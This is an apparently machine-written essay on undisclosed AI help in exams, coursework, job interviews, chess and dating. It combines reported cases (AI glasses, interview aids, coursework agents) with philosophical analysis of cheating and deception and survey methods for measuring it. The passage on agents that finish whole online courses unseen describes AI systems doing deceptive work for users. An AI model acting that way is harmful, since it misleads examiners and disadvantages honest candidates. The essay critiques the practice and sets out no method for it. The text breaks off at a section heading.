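# Undisclosed AI Help in Exams, Hiring, Chess, Dating and Work, and What AI Assistants Should Do About It

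## What undisclosed AI help is and where it occurs

AI help is undisclosed when the person judging or relying on the work does not know about it. Undisclosed help occurs in exams, coursework, job interviews, chess and paid professional work, and on dating apps. *Is Using AI in a Job Interview Cheating?* (Rumage, 2026) describes a typical case. Cristina Flaschen, who founded the software company Pandium, was interviewing an applicant by video for a junior developer job. He had little to add to his résumé, even about a company he claimed to have co-founded. Flaschen then noticed AI-generated text reflected in his glasses.

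In a different part of the same hiring process, Flaschen lets applicants use AI. Her coding test is a two-hour, in-person session that her team joins, and almost every applicant over the past couple of years has used AI in it. They still have to explain their thinking and debug the code. This help is disclosed because the people judging the work know about it. The definition depends on what the judge knows, not on how much the AI contributed or whether a rule forbade it. The Institute of Student Employers (ISE), a British association of graduate recruiters, counts the use of AI in interviews "without disclosure or permission" as misconduct, but AI use can be permitted without being disclosed, or disclosed without being permitted. For example, an employer may allow AI in cover letters and never learn which applicants used it, or a candidate may openly admit to using a banned tool.

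Concealment is an active step to keep the judge from learning about the help, such as a false denial. A student who hands in an essay with a chatbot's paragraphs in it and does not mention them leaves the help undisclosed. The student conceals it if the teacher asks and the student denies it.

Most of the cases that cause trouble arise in contests, meaning settings where people compete for something scarce, such as a grade, a job, a title or a partner. The judge is whoever evaluates the work or relies on it. In an exam hall or at a chess tournament, the judge has an official role, while on a dating app the judge is the other person. Scientific American's *So You Fell for a Robot* describes a woman messaging two matches and choosing between them, unaware that one writes the replies personally and the other leaves them to a bot.

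The target ability is the quality that a test or contest exists to reveal. The judge is often more interested in this ability than in the submitted work. A teacher who gives thirty students the same circuit problem wants to know whether each of them can solve it, and does not need thirty solutions. Matt Erhard, a recruiter whom Rumage interviewed, looks for personality and communication style as well as knowledge, and he cannot assess those unless he hears candidates in their own words. Professional work is harder to classify, because a client who pays for a translation may want only a correct translation, and then it is not obvious that the client is judging any ability of the translator.

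### Older forms of hidden help

Hidden help is much older than AI. *AI-Assisted Devices in University Written Examinations* (2026), a preprint that reviews six decades of research on exam cheating, cites a 1966 survey by Harp and Taietz in which half the students admitted to cheating on term papers. In a 1964 study by Bowers, 39% of students reported serious cheating in tests, although 80% agreed they had a moral duty not to cheat.

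Traditionally, a ghostwriter or a company selling essays to order wrote the work, and the student submitted it under their own name. Under a policy announced in May 2026, Queen's University in Canada counts handing an assignment entirely to AI as ghostwriting, even in courses that permit AI, according to The Korea Daily's *AI cheating agent* (2026).

Undisclosed help from machines appeared first in chess. A chess engine is a program that plays far better than any human, and engines have run on ordinary phones for many years. A player who secretly consults one gets advice within seconds, almost for free. For a long time, no comparable tool existed for essays, interviews or flirting.

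AI's most obvious effect has been to lower the price of undisclosed help. A ghostwriter charges for every essay. Silent Student, a service from a Wyoming startup that completes college coursework, costs $11.99 a month for one or two subjects and $49.99 for an unlimited personal plan, according to The Korea Daily. Cost and effort also affect how many people cheat. *AI-Assisted Devices in University Written Examinations* reviews research in which the strongest predictor of cheating was how easy students believed it would be.

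Speed has probably mattered more, because it made AI help possible during live events. For 羊城晚报's (Yangcheng Evening News) *面试时可3秒作答、窗口“隐身”！AI“枪手”潜入招聘考场* (2026), reporters at the Guangzhou daily staged mock interviews to test products that answer an interviewer's questions. Answers began to appear about three seconds after each question ended. Some of the products cost only tens of yuan, others a little over a hundred. A ghostwriter can't work that fast, and getting help during a live exam used to require another person working in real time. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) recalls a 2024 case in which a Japanese teenager allegedly photographed university entrance exam questions through camera glasses and shared them with outsiders.

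Each of those outsiders was a potential witness, as is a ghostwriter. People who help someone cheat may boast about it, quarrel with the cheat, or confess. When the help comes from an AI system, no one else needs to know. It can still leave traces. Students use Silent Student's agent by logging in to their school accounts through its app, so the company presumably holds records that tie names to courses. But those records are much less likely to lead to a cheat's exposure than a former friend is.

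### What current assistants can do

Undisclosed AI help matters largely because the answers are good. An assistant is a general AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers its user's requests, and by late 2026 the best assistants can do most written undergraduate work. A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied the question for five months and published its report in August (MIT, 2026). Higher Ed Dive quotes its central finding, that AI can give credible solutions and reasonable responses "to almost any written assignment in our undergraduate curriculum". The finding covers essays, mathematics and science problems, proofs and coding assignments, according to *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets* (Constantin, 2026). The work takes seconds, according to *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (AFP,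 2026). MIT's coursework is not easy, so the result very likely holds for most other universities. Credible answers may not be excellent, but they are good enough for a student who only needs to pass.

The committee concluded that grades become less reliable as evidence of what a student has learned, but it worried more that many uses of AI take away the chance to learn at all. Hiring may show a similar effect. In *Recruiter reveals broken Zoom interview etiquette* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Sara Nibler, a recruiter who conducts over 600 interviews a year, says that senior software developers recently struggled with a timed skills test that earlier groups had passed easily. She blames their habit of leaving the coding to AI. This is one recruiter's impression, and other explanations are possible.

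Assistants can also carry on a casual conversation. In a 2025 preprint cited by Scientific American, judges chatted at the same time with a human and with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that is now well over a year old. They took the model for the human 73% of the time.

### Kinds of tool

The simplest tool is an ordinary AI assistant, opened in a browser or on a phone. A student might paste in a question, or a dating-app user might paste in a match's last message and ask for a reply. Some job candidates try this during an interview. In October 2024, xAI co-founder Greg Yang wrote that a candidate had tried to use Claude while talking to him, "but it was way too obvious" (Fortune, 2024).

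Besides general-purpose assistants, companies sell AI products designed for specific situations. "Wingman" apps such as Rizz and YourMove AI suggest replies to screenshots of a dating chat. Live interview aids turn the interviewer's speech into text, generate an answer and display it for the candidate to read aloud. The best known is Cluely, which two Columbia University dropouts launched in 2025 with an invitation to "cheat on everything". In the ISE's 2026 survey, 66% of responding employers reported at least one graduate misusing AI in an interview, according to Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026).

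Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks in other software without a person directing each step. Silent Student is one example. The student logs in and picks a course, and the agent finds the assignments in the online classroom and enters the answers. It can also write essays, and it asks the student for final approval before submission. In the company's demonstration video, the agent finished a mock assignment in 3 minutes and 33 seconds and scored 8 out of 8. An advertisement is weak evidence of how the product performs on real courses, though MIT's finding makes the claim easy to believe. The New York Times reported in August 2026 that some American students were handing whole online courses to agents and spending the time on their phones or on games, according to IT之家's *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story. A student who pastes a question into a chatbot has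 at least seen it, but an agent does the work without the student reading the questions or using the target ability.

### Wearable devices in supervised exams

Students have cheated less in supervised exams than in take-home and untimed work, because cheating in an exam hall took effort and carried a real risk of discovery. Wearable AI weakens both deterrents. Smart glasses with a camera can send an exam question to a language model and show the answer on the lens.

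Meng Zili and Zhang Jun, engineers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), tested a commercial pair of AI glasses on an undergraduate electrical engineering exam in 2025. The glasses scored 92.5%, which placed them in the top five of more than 100 students. Liu, in *AI glasses are aiding cheating in exams. Test-obsessed Asia is ground zero*, reports a class average of 72. This controlled test covered a single exam and did not show whether a candidate could wear the glasses unnoticed.

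In May 2026, South Korean examiners caught three candidates wearing AI glasses in engineering certification exams, and later caught two more in an English test (Jung, 2026, *As AI glasses get harder to detect, universities scramble*). An applicant to study medicine or dentistry at National Taiwan University wore a pair in the entrance exam and lost their entire score (OECD, 2026, *AI Smart Glasses Used for Cheating in Taiwan University Entrance Exam*). South China Agricultural University disciplined several students for taking smart glasses and other devices into exam rooms (Global Times, 2026, *Guangdong university punishes students for using smart glasses to cheat in exams*). The University of Auckland has also disciplined a student.

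AI glasses are easy to get. Students in China rent them for $6 to $12 a day, according to Barrientos in *Students Found a New Way to “See” Answers*, and Meta alone sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. China screened all glasses at its 2026 college entrance exam, which more than ten million people take, and South Korea's education ministry told local offices to treat AI glasses as prohibited items. Universities have moved more slowly. Seoul National University told Jung that it had not yet discussed the matter, and three other leading Korean universities had no dedicated guidelines.

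Nobody knows how many candidates go uncaught. Thomas Corbin, who studies assessment at Deakin University in Australia, told Times Higher Education that most known cases came to light by "happenstance". Ofqual's *Cheating in exams with high-tech smart devices poses growing threat* gives 2,225 phone and smart-device offences in England in summer 2025, or 44.3% of all student malpractice, but this count combines ordinary phones with other devices and does not show how many candidates consulted an AI.

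*AI-Assisted Devices in University Written Examinations* concludes from this that once covert help is feasible and invigilators cannot reliably spot it, passing a closed-book exam is no longer evidence of anyone's competence, even an honest candidate's. That seems too strong, because the damage depends on how many candidates cheat. A pass is still good evidence if one candidate in a thousand cheats, but not if one in four does, and nobody has measured the share who cheat with AI glasses. The preprint's survey of devices also relies on manufacturers' specifications and consumer reviews, since its author did not buy or test any devices.

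The direction of change is harder to dispute. In summer 2026 HKUST compared two consumer models of smart glasses and tested six detection methods, and it still recommends mainly human measures: strict bans, patrols and physical inspection of frames. Ulrich Speidel, a computer scientist at Auckland, thinks his university has exam cheating under control for now, but he expects "checkmate" once the same technology fits into a contact lens. Corbin thinks universities have already reached that point.

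### Three open questions

The same three questions come up in all these settings: when hidden help is wrong, what anyone can know about it, and what an assistant should do when someone asks for it.

The companies that sell these tools defend them. Silent Student's makers told the Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo that most repetitive assignments take hours and teach little, and that the final responsibility lies with students. Cluely's founders call the standard coding tests useless. Some of those tests may be useless, but schools and employers still use bad tests to award grades and jobs, and people who take them honestly lose out. Silent Student's makers also reserve the right to suspend the accounts of professors and teaching assistants, which seems inconsistent with the idea that there is nothing to hide.

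Flaschen detected the help because she happened to see a reflection. Most interviewers notice only a pause or an oddly formal phrase, and nervous people produce both without any help. A judge who did not see the help can try to infer it from the finished work, or can arrange in advance to have evidence of how the work was done.

The assistant usually has even less information than the judge. A request to solve a circuit problem reads the same whether it comes from a student revising at home or a candidate in the middle of an exam. An assistant that answers all such requests will therefore help some candidates during exams, but refusing them all would deny help to students who are revising. Sometimes, though, the user makes the situation clear by saying that they are in an interview right now.

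## When hidden help is cheating, deception or neither

The applicant whose glasses reflected AI-generated text may have done three things wrong. If the company had told candidates not to use AI, he broke a rule he accepted by taking part. He also led Flaschen to believe he was answering from his own knowledge. If she had hired him, he would probably have taken the job from someone better qualified. People tend to call all three cheating, but a person can do any one without the other two.

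The philosopher J. S. Russell thinks the word "cheating" covers too many kinds of wrong to be helpful. MacRae (2024) defends the word against him in *A functional analysis of cheating and corruption in sports*. With AI help, it is easier to define the separate wrongs first and then see which cases count as cheating.

### Rule-breaking, deception and unfair shares

The legal theorist Stuart Green defines cheating as violating "a fair and fairly enforced rule" to get an advantage over someone in the same cooperative arrangement. Arnold, reviewing Green's book *Lying, Cheating, and Stealing*, finds the definition plausible. Green's example is a driver who passes a traffic jam on the shoulder. Everyone can see the driver do it, so cheating does not require deception. Someone who accepts the terms of an exam, game or application and then breaks them does something wrong even without gaining an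 advantage.

Those terms often forbid the most useful tools, and Bernard Suits's definition of a game helps to explain why. Suits says that playing a game means pursuing a goal "using only means permitted by the rules", where the rules exclude more efficient means and the players accept them because they make the game possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) gives the example of a marathon runner, who may not use a bicycle. Suits thought that someone who intends to break the rules whenever nobody is looking is not really playing, even if the chance never comes. Exams fit this definition only partly, since hardly anyone sits an exam for its own sake. But they restrict means for a similar reason, because an examiner would learn nothing from a copied model answer, even though copying is the most efficient way to fill the page.

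On the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. With hidden AI help, the false belief is about the user, and it may concern what they did rather than what they can do. Sahebi and Montefiore (2026), in *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it*, imagine someone who tidies their meeting notes with ChatGPT and then hears a colleague praise how clear they are. The colleague may be right that this person can write clear notes, but is wrong that they have just done so. Similarly, a strong student who hands in an AI-written essay may be right to say "I could have written it myself", but the teacher still has a false belief about what the essay demonstrates.

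An unfair share is harder to define, because people disagree about what should decide who gets what. On the meritocratic view, one of several in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity*, a position should go to the best-qualified applicant. Someone then takes an unfair share if they knowingly get a scarce good ahead of a person with a better claim to it, through something that should not have counted. *Priority and Position*, following the philosophers Brighouse and Swift, calls a good positional when its value to its owner depends on the owner's rank among others. University grades are partly positional. An undeserved top grade makes everyone else's top grades slightly less useful in a job application, whereas an undeserved pass in a hobby course leaves nobody worse off.

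Each of these wrongs can also occur without the others. A sample course policy in Carnegie Mellon University's *Examples of possible academic integrity policies* encourages students to use AI but requires them to attach their exact prompts and the AI's full response. A student who credits ChatGPT but leaves out the attachment breaks that rule without deceiving anyone or gaining an advantage over anyone. In another of Sahebi and Montefiore's examples, a dead woman's best friend delivers a eulogy that an AI wrote. This involves only deception, because no rule forbids it and nobody is competing.

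When someone gets an unfair share without breaking rules or deceiving anyone, the people who run the contest are usually responsible. Suppose an employer openly allows any AI in a take-home test for a job that requires working without it, and the applicant with the most expensive assistant beats a better-qualified one. The employer deserves most of the blame. Sometimes nobody is to blame, as when bad luck decides a match. The philosopher Dixon, whose account appears in Human Kinetics' *Competition and fair play*, counts that as a failed contest too.

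### The inference argument

The most general argument against hidden help is about deception, and it applies even where no rule mentions AI:

1. The judge infers the target ability from the work.
2. AI help breaks that inference, because the work could look just as good if the person lacked the ability.
3. The user knows both of these things.
4. So a user who submits the work and says nothing knowingly misleads the judge about what the work demonstrates.

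This establishes deception, but deception is not always wrong all things considered. Sahebi and Montefiore think that withholding the information is wrong if the other person deserves to have it, but that other reasons can outweigh this wrong. For example, the friend at the funeral may have been too grief-stricken to write anything in time.

There is some evidence on how badly AI help undermines the inference from a mark to a student's ability. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) treats this as a problem of validity, meaning whether a mark measures what it is supposed to measure. It cites a compulsory undergraduate course that replaced its take-home exam, which permitted AI, with a supervised one in 2025. The failure rate was 18.4% that year, having never exceeded 5.7% between 2021 and 2024. The content and the examiner stayed the same, but other things changed at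 the same time. The failure rate was also low in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so part of the gap probably comes from the take-home format.

A randomised trial in Türkiye, which the same paper cites, is more convincing. Nearly 1,000 secondary-school students practised mathematics, some of them with unrestricted access to GPT-4. Those students did 48% better than the control group while practising, but about 17% worse in an exam they took straight afterwards without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

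### Is skill with AI the target ability?

Defenders of hidden help often argue that judges assess the wrong thing. For example, software engineers use AI every day, so a coding test without it measures something the job may no longer require. Employers disagree about allowing AI in interviews. Amazon and Google disqualify applicants they catch using it, according to Rumage, and even Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant, has so far banned it from interviews. Meta has been trying out a coding interview that includes an AI assistant.

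The objection is sometimes right about the test. Where AI is part of the job, *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) suggests letting candidates use it and assessing how they break a problem down, check the output, debug it, and explain and modify the result. But this is an argument for open use, because an interviewer who does not know that a candidate used AI cannot assess how well they used it.

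Even when everyone knows AI was used, the finished work is poor evidence of a person's skill with it. *Positioning Generative Artificial Intelligence in STEM Assessment* (2026) warns that students with unrestricted access can get polished solutions with minimal engagement, in which case the results reflect the tool's capability more than their own. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), which reviews 22 publications on measuring competence with AI, recommends judging advanced use from the person's decisions and the traces they leave while working. An applicant who pastes in the question and reads out the reply has shown very little of this skill.

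Skill with AI can be the target ability only if the judge has chosen it. The management scholar Ethan Mollick compares AI to the calculator and argues that assessment has to change because AI is here to stay. That is a good reason for examiners to change the exam, but it doesn't entitle candidates to act as if the exam has already changed. Candidates who think the test is foolish can say so or apply elsewhere.

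### Does the help really hide anything?

A different objection accepts what the judge is trying to assess but denies that AI help obscures it. In *Authorship without writing*, Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue that a researcher who has a language model write even a complete draft can, under specific conditions, resemble a senior author who supplies ideas and judgement while junior colleagues do the writing. If readers infer only that the researcher directed the work and takes responsibility for it, they are still correct. By contrast, The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Ghost in the Machine* (2026) calls substantial undeclared drafting by AI a form of ghost authorship.

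The two are closer on hiding the help than they look. Hurshman and colleagues want fields to recognise such use as legitimate, and they disclose in their preprint that ChatGPT helped to format one box. The comparison with senior authors works because scientists know that senior authors often don't write the first draft, so it will fully apply to AI once readers expect AI drafts too. It applies poorly to a student essay, because the teacher usually wants to see whether the student can draft.

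Perhaps judges already expect AI help, in which case silence misleads nobody. In a 2025 survey by the networking app Blind, which Rumage cites, 20% of US workers said they had secretly used AI in job interviews, and more than half of respondents called AI help the norm. The philosopher Thomas Carson describes a similar case, in which two cynical negotiators each know that the other routinely misstates his limits. When one says "That is the highest I can go", Carson does not count it as a lie, because the speaker is not vouching for its truth in that setting.

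But each negotiator knows that the other is probably bluffing, and knows that the other knows it. An interviewer who has read Blind's survey knows only that some candidates use AI. She may mark everyone down a little, including the honest ones, and still overrate the candidate reading AI answers from a screen. The objection holds where both sides expect hidden help and know that the other does too, as may be true for some clients and some people on dating apps.

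The user may also be wrong about what the judge assumes. A student may have one course that bans AI and another that encourages it, and may honestly but mistakenly think that a teacher doesn't mind. Many philosophers use "deceive" only for intentional cases, so on their view this student has misled the teacher without deceiving them.

### Silence, denial and signed declarations

A user who hides AI help without saying anything false has not lied on the traditional definition, which requires a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on lying therefore does not count "lies of omission" as lies. But a person can deceive without making a statement, as in Kant's example of packing a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief. The definition of deception in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* also includes deliberately withholding information from someone who then draws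 a false conclusion.

Some philosophers hold that keeping a person ignorant is not deceiving them. On that view, a client who never wondered who wrote a text has no false belief and so has not been deceived. But a student who submits an AI-written essay under their own name gives the teacher evidence that the student wrote it. This meets even a strict definition of deception, which requires the deceiver to produce the evidence for the false belief. The student could still say they foresaw the false belief without intending it, but that is hard to accept from someone who wanted a good grade, because the grade depended on that belief.

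Silence can also count as a statement. In *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case, a prospective juror stayed silent and kept his hand down when the court questioned the panel. The court treated this as answering "no" and found him guilty of perjury. Similarly, when a lecturer asks students to raise a hand if they used AI, keeping a hand down means "no". If a course policy requires students to cite all AI use, handing in a paper without such a citation arguably also implies that the student used none.

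A false denial is usually a lie. It is also harder to excuse than silence, because the judge showed that the answer matters by asking. Some users will look for a true answer that misleads, such as "I don't even have a ChatGPT account" from a student who used Claude. Philosophers call this paltering, and although it is not a lie by the traditional definition, it conceals the help just as well.

One of Carson's examples closely fits suspected AI use. A student tells a dean that he did not cheat in an exam. He doesn't expect the dean to believe him, but he knows that the dean punishes only students who confess. On the traditional definition, the student is not lying, since he does not intend to be believed. Carson says the student is lying, because he warrants, or guarantees, that his statement is true. Critics answer that nobody can guarantee something to a listener who already knows it is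 false. Carson seems to be right, at least where the denial goes on an official record that other people will rely on.

A signed declaration makes the guarantee explicit. A student who signs "I completed this work without AI" after using it has lied and has usually broken a rule as well. If the form states the rule clearly, the student can no longer plead ignorance of it. The case is weaker when everyone signs the form without reading it. The philosopher Jennifer Saul discusses slogans that a totalitarian state forces people to repeat, and thinks it somewhat reasonable to say that they stop being genuine lies once everyone knows they are false. A declaration that every student ticks and no examiner believes would be somewhat like those slogans. Most declarations are very different, because many of the people who sign them are telling the truth.

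### Hard cases

Almost nobody objects to undisclosed spelling correction, because being a good speller rarely matters. Sahebi and Montefiore point out that people would be less forgiving at a spelling bee, where spelling is the ability being tested. A rule can be stricter than honesty or fairness requires. Another of Carnegie Mellon University's sample policies forbids generative AI at every stage, including brainstorming. A student who fixes commas with ChatGPT breaks that rule without misleading the teacher about anything important.

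Practising with AI before an exam raises none of the three problems if the candidate then sits the exam unaided. The ability they show is their own, and the Turkish students who practised with unrestricted GPT-4 mostly harmed their own results. Cheating can begin before a contest, and Wolf-Root (2019) examines such "pre-game cheating" in sport, but practice alone isn't enough. Giving a leaked exam paper to an assistant would be cheating. Memorising AI-written answers to likely questions is a borderline case, though candidates memorised other people's answers long before language models existed.

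Listeners mostly know that politicians use speechwriters, and they correctly infer only that the politician endorses the speech. Anderson, in *If using ChatGPT is cheating, what about ghostwriting?*, calls the public's acceptance of ghostwriting "begrudging". In a school debating contest, judges infer that students wrote their own speeches, so using a speechwriter would mislead them and usually break the rules. Disclosure does not answer every complaint. In February 2023 Vanderbilt University emailed its students about a fatal shooting at another university, with a disclaimer in tiny type that credited OpenAI's software. The email deceived no one who read to the end, but a student might still have felt that not writing it personally showed a lack of care.

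*Generative AI as a Design Variable* (2026) distinguishes AI that gives peripheral assistance from AI that replaces the ability under test. The paper is about AI in general, but this is also the most useful distinction for judging a disabled candidate's support tool. Software that reads questions aloud to a dyslexic candidate is peripheral in a history exam, but in a reading test it replaces the ability being tested. In an interview, a candidate who cannot speak may type their own answers and have a synthetic voice read them out, but a tool that composes the answers does what the interviewer wanted to see the candidate do. Exam offices often approve support tools without telling the marker, to protect the candidate's privacy. In the history exam, the marker would still judge the candidate's knowledge of history correctly without knowing about the software.

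A harder case is a candidate who uses a peripheral tool without permission, perhaps because asking would reveal the disability. This breaks a rule, but it creates no false belief about the ability being assessed and takes nothing from anyone with a better claim. A rule that makes no exception for disability may be unfair, and breaking an unfair rule is not cheating on Green's definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on sport describes a similar argument about "compensatory" cheating, which aims to restore fairness after an injustice. The danger is that candidates would decide for themselves how much help is peripheral, and they have an interest in the answer. Asking for permission is much safer where the procedure for it is decent.

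Some chess events allow engines. Using one there is clearly not cheating under Suits's definition, because the engine is a permitted means, and opponents know about it. Secretly consulting an engine at an ordinary tournament involves all three wrongs.

Oliver Leaman argued that if both sides in a sport accept cheating as an option, nobody suffers an injustice. Fred D'Agostino's idea of a game's "ethos", the unwritten conventions about how players apply its rules, can give this some support, because a rule that everyone ignores may no longer be part of the game. MacRae replies that fairness is not the only thing that matters. If each team deliberately injures the other's equally good best player, the teams remain on equal terms, but the match is a worse test of skill. Similarly, an exam in which every candidate secretly uses AI may treat them all alike and still fail to measure what any of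 them can do.

The claim that "everyone" uses AI help is usually an exaggeration. Henry Kirk, who co-founded an engineering agency, told CNBC that more than half of 700 applicants used AI in a coding test despite explicit instructions not to. That could still leave over 300 people who followed the instructions and were at a disadvantage.

In the table, deception means a false belief about the target ability or about how the person showed it.

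| Case | Breaks an accepted rule? | Deceives the judge? | Takes an unfair share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction in an ordinary essay | Rarely | Only trivially | No |
| Spelling correction in a spelling bee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI practice, then an unaided exam | No | No | No |
| Politician's speechwriter | No | Hardly, since listeners expect one | No |
| Approved disability tool, peripheral to the target ability | No | No | No |
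| The same tool without approval | Yes, though the rule may be unfair | No | No |
| Secret tool that replaces the target ability | Usually | Yes | Yes, in a contest |
| Engine in a chess event that allows engines | No | No | No |
| Rule that most candidates secretly break | Yes | Yes | Yes, from those who obey |
| Rule that everyone breaks, as the judge knows | Doubtful | No | Probably not |

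## Exams and coursework

Universities cannot tell how many students use hidden AI help by counting the ones they catch, because markers miss most of them. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, tested this at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023. They created accounts for 33 fake psychology students and submitted 63 scripts to five at-home exams, about 5% of the scripts in each. GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, wrote all 63 from standard prompts, and the researchers barely edited the text. The markers, who did not know about the test, flagged four of these scripts for misconduct or poor practice of any kind and missed the other 94%.

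The fake students also did well. Their grades averaged about half a degree class above those of real students, and only 16% of real scripts beat the median AI script in the same exam. The AI essays scored poorly only in a final-year module, which had just three of them. Some of the real students had probably used AI too, so the study was not strictly comparing AI work with honest work.

The 94% figure comes from a test of GPT-4, which is long out of date, and Reading's exam software had no AI detector. But models write better than they did in 2023, and a real cheat can edit the text, so markers working without a detector are unlikely to have got better at spotting it. Suspicion also doesn't always lead to a misconduct case. *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025) cites evidence that markers who think they have spotted AI text are not confident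 about starting an investigation.

### How a list experiment works

The alternative is to ask students, who have good reasons to lie. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, surveyed students at a Vietnamese university where a first offence means failing the subject and a repeat offence means expulsion. A promise of anonymity may not reassure someone in that position. A list experiment, which the statisticians Raghavarao and Federer introduced in 1979, lets people admit to something without telling even the researcher:

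1. The researcher splits the respondents into two groups at random.
2. One group reads several innocent statements, such as "winter is my favourite season", and reports only how many of them are true.
3. The other group reads the same statements plus one more, such as "I used AI to cheat", and also reports only a number.
4. The researcher subtracts the average of the group with the shorter list from the average of the group with the longer one.

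Suppose the two groups average 1.50 and 1.59 true statements per person, or 150 and 159 for every 100 people. Random assignment makes the groups alike in everything else, so the nine extra must come from the cheating statement, and the estimate is 9%. Nobody can tell which nine people they were, because a student who answers "2" may like winter and wear glasses.

The method fails if people miscount, lie about their total or answer the innocent statements differently because of the sensitive one. It also loses its anonymity at the lowest and highest totals, since a student who reports that every statement on the longer list is true has admitted to the sensitive one. Nguyen and Goto therefore included one statement that most students would accept and another that most would reject. Newton, whose longer list had seven statements, offered "0 or 7" as a single answer.

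Careless answers are harder to deal with. In Newton's pilot, many people failed a practice question because they entered the position of the one true statement instead of the number of true statements. Carelessness can also look like cheating. People who pick a number at random average 2.5 on a five-statement list and 2 on a four-statement list, so each adds half as much to the estimate as someone who cheated.

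### The Science study

Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and his co-authors Smirnov and Kizilcec used this indirect method in the largest study of undergraduates' AI use so far, which *Science* published on May 21, 2026. More than 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities took part in spring 2024, according to Kapoor, who interviewed Chirikov for the University of California. About two-thirds used generative AI, and almost 40% used it at least monthly. Low-income, female and racially underrepresented students used it less.

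The study's main estimate is that at least 9% had used AI to cheat. Accounts of the study differ on whether this means 9% of all students or only of those who use AI. Kapoor reports it as a share of AI users, which would make it about 6% of all students.

The rate was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. Chirikov says the study cannot show whether frequent use leads students to cheat or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more often. The gap could also arise because daily users have far more occasions to break a rule at least once.

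Cheating was more common outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Newton's British data show the same pattern. Non-science students made up about 41% of the people he asked directly and 53% of the 65 who admitted cheating. Essays may be part of the reason, because chatbots in 2024 could write a passable essay more reliably than they could solve a hard problem set.

Chirikov considers the 9% conservative, and he told Kapoor that the survey already feels like it's "from a past life". Students' use of AI has grown since. In British surveys by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, the share of students using AI for assessed work rose from 53% in 2024 to 94% in HEPI's *Gen AI Survey 2026* (2026). Much of that use is legitimate, so cheating may not have grown as fast.

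### Margins of error and direct questions

The list experiment's anonymity makes its estimate less precise, because people differ in how many innocent statements apply to them. The standard error is √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s is the spread of answers in each group and n is the number of people in it. In Vietnam the actual averages were 1.821 for 457 students and 2.058 for 467. The difference gives an estimate of 23.7% with a standard error of 6.8 percentage points, so the plausible range is about 10% to 37%. Asking the 457 students directly gives a standard error of about 1.4 points. The list experiment would have needed about 24 times as many students to match that.

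The Science study had enough students to give precise estimates. If all 95,000 had taken part in two equal groups, and their answers had varied as much as those in Vietnam, the margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 5,000, it would be about 5.5 points, which would still leave a clear gap between 26% and 7%.

Estimates for smaller subgroups can be nonsensical. Nguyen and Goto report that about 33% of women in their later years of study had cheated with ChatGPT, 43 percentage points more than among newly enrolled women. This implies that about -10% of newly enrolled women had cheated.

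Direct questions gave much lower figures in both of the smaller studies. Only 9.6% of the Vietnamese students said "yes" when asked whether they had cheated. In August 2024, Newton recruited British undergraduates through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take surveys anonymously. The list experiment gave a figure of 21.9%, compared with 8.9% for the direct question. Students apparently did not trust Prolific's anonymity enough to admit to cheating, or did not like to call themselves cheats even in private.

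Fear of punishment probably matters more than embarrassment. Admitting an intention to cheat is embarrassing too, but universities don't expel students for intentions. When Nguyen and Goto asked students whether they intended to cheat in future, the gap nearly vanished. The list gave an estimate of 21.6%, and the direct question gave 22.5%.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) analysed three decades of list experiments and compared the bias of direct questions with the imprecision of indirect ones. According to a summary by PoliSciData, it found that the bias is often below 10 points. The gaps in Vietnam and Britain are 14 and 13 points, but each is only about twice its standard error, so the true gaps could be no larger than usual. The range for Newton's 21.9% extends down to about 9%, so it may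 not conflict with the American figure.

### When students know that AI is forbidden

A survey led from Edinburgh Napier University asked students, without using the word "cheat", whether they would use AI for part or all of an assessment after being told not to. More than 6,000 students at seven universities in England, Scotland and Northern Ireland took part, according to Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026). Of those who used AI in their studies, 67% said they would not do this, and 5.2% admitted to doing it "most of the time" or "always".

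That leaves more than a quarter of users in between. They are harder to classify than the 5.2%, but a student who ignores a ban once a year still hands in work that misleads a teacher. Since 32% of the sample did not use AI for their studies, the users who did not rule out breaking a ban make up a little over a fifth of all students surveyed.

These figures come from asking people directly about misconduct, so the true ones are probably higher. They also changed during the analysis. *It is a temptation to get it to do the work…* (Gow and Illingworth, 2026), an April preview based on over 7,000 responses, reported that more than 10% used AI for all or most assessments even if told not to, and that a further 20% sometimes did. The later figure of 5.2% is presumably better than the preview's 10%-plus, but the drop is large, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on either.

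Gow and Illingworth conclude that most students are honest most of the time. They also dispute the claim that everyone uses AI, but their finding that 32% of students don't use it is hard to reconcile with HEPI's finding that 95% do. HEPI's sample was smaller, at 1,054, and the two surveys may have attracted different students. Students are suspicious of one another, with 80% agreeing that AI had increased cheating.

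### Unclear and varying rules

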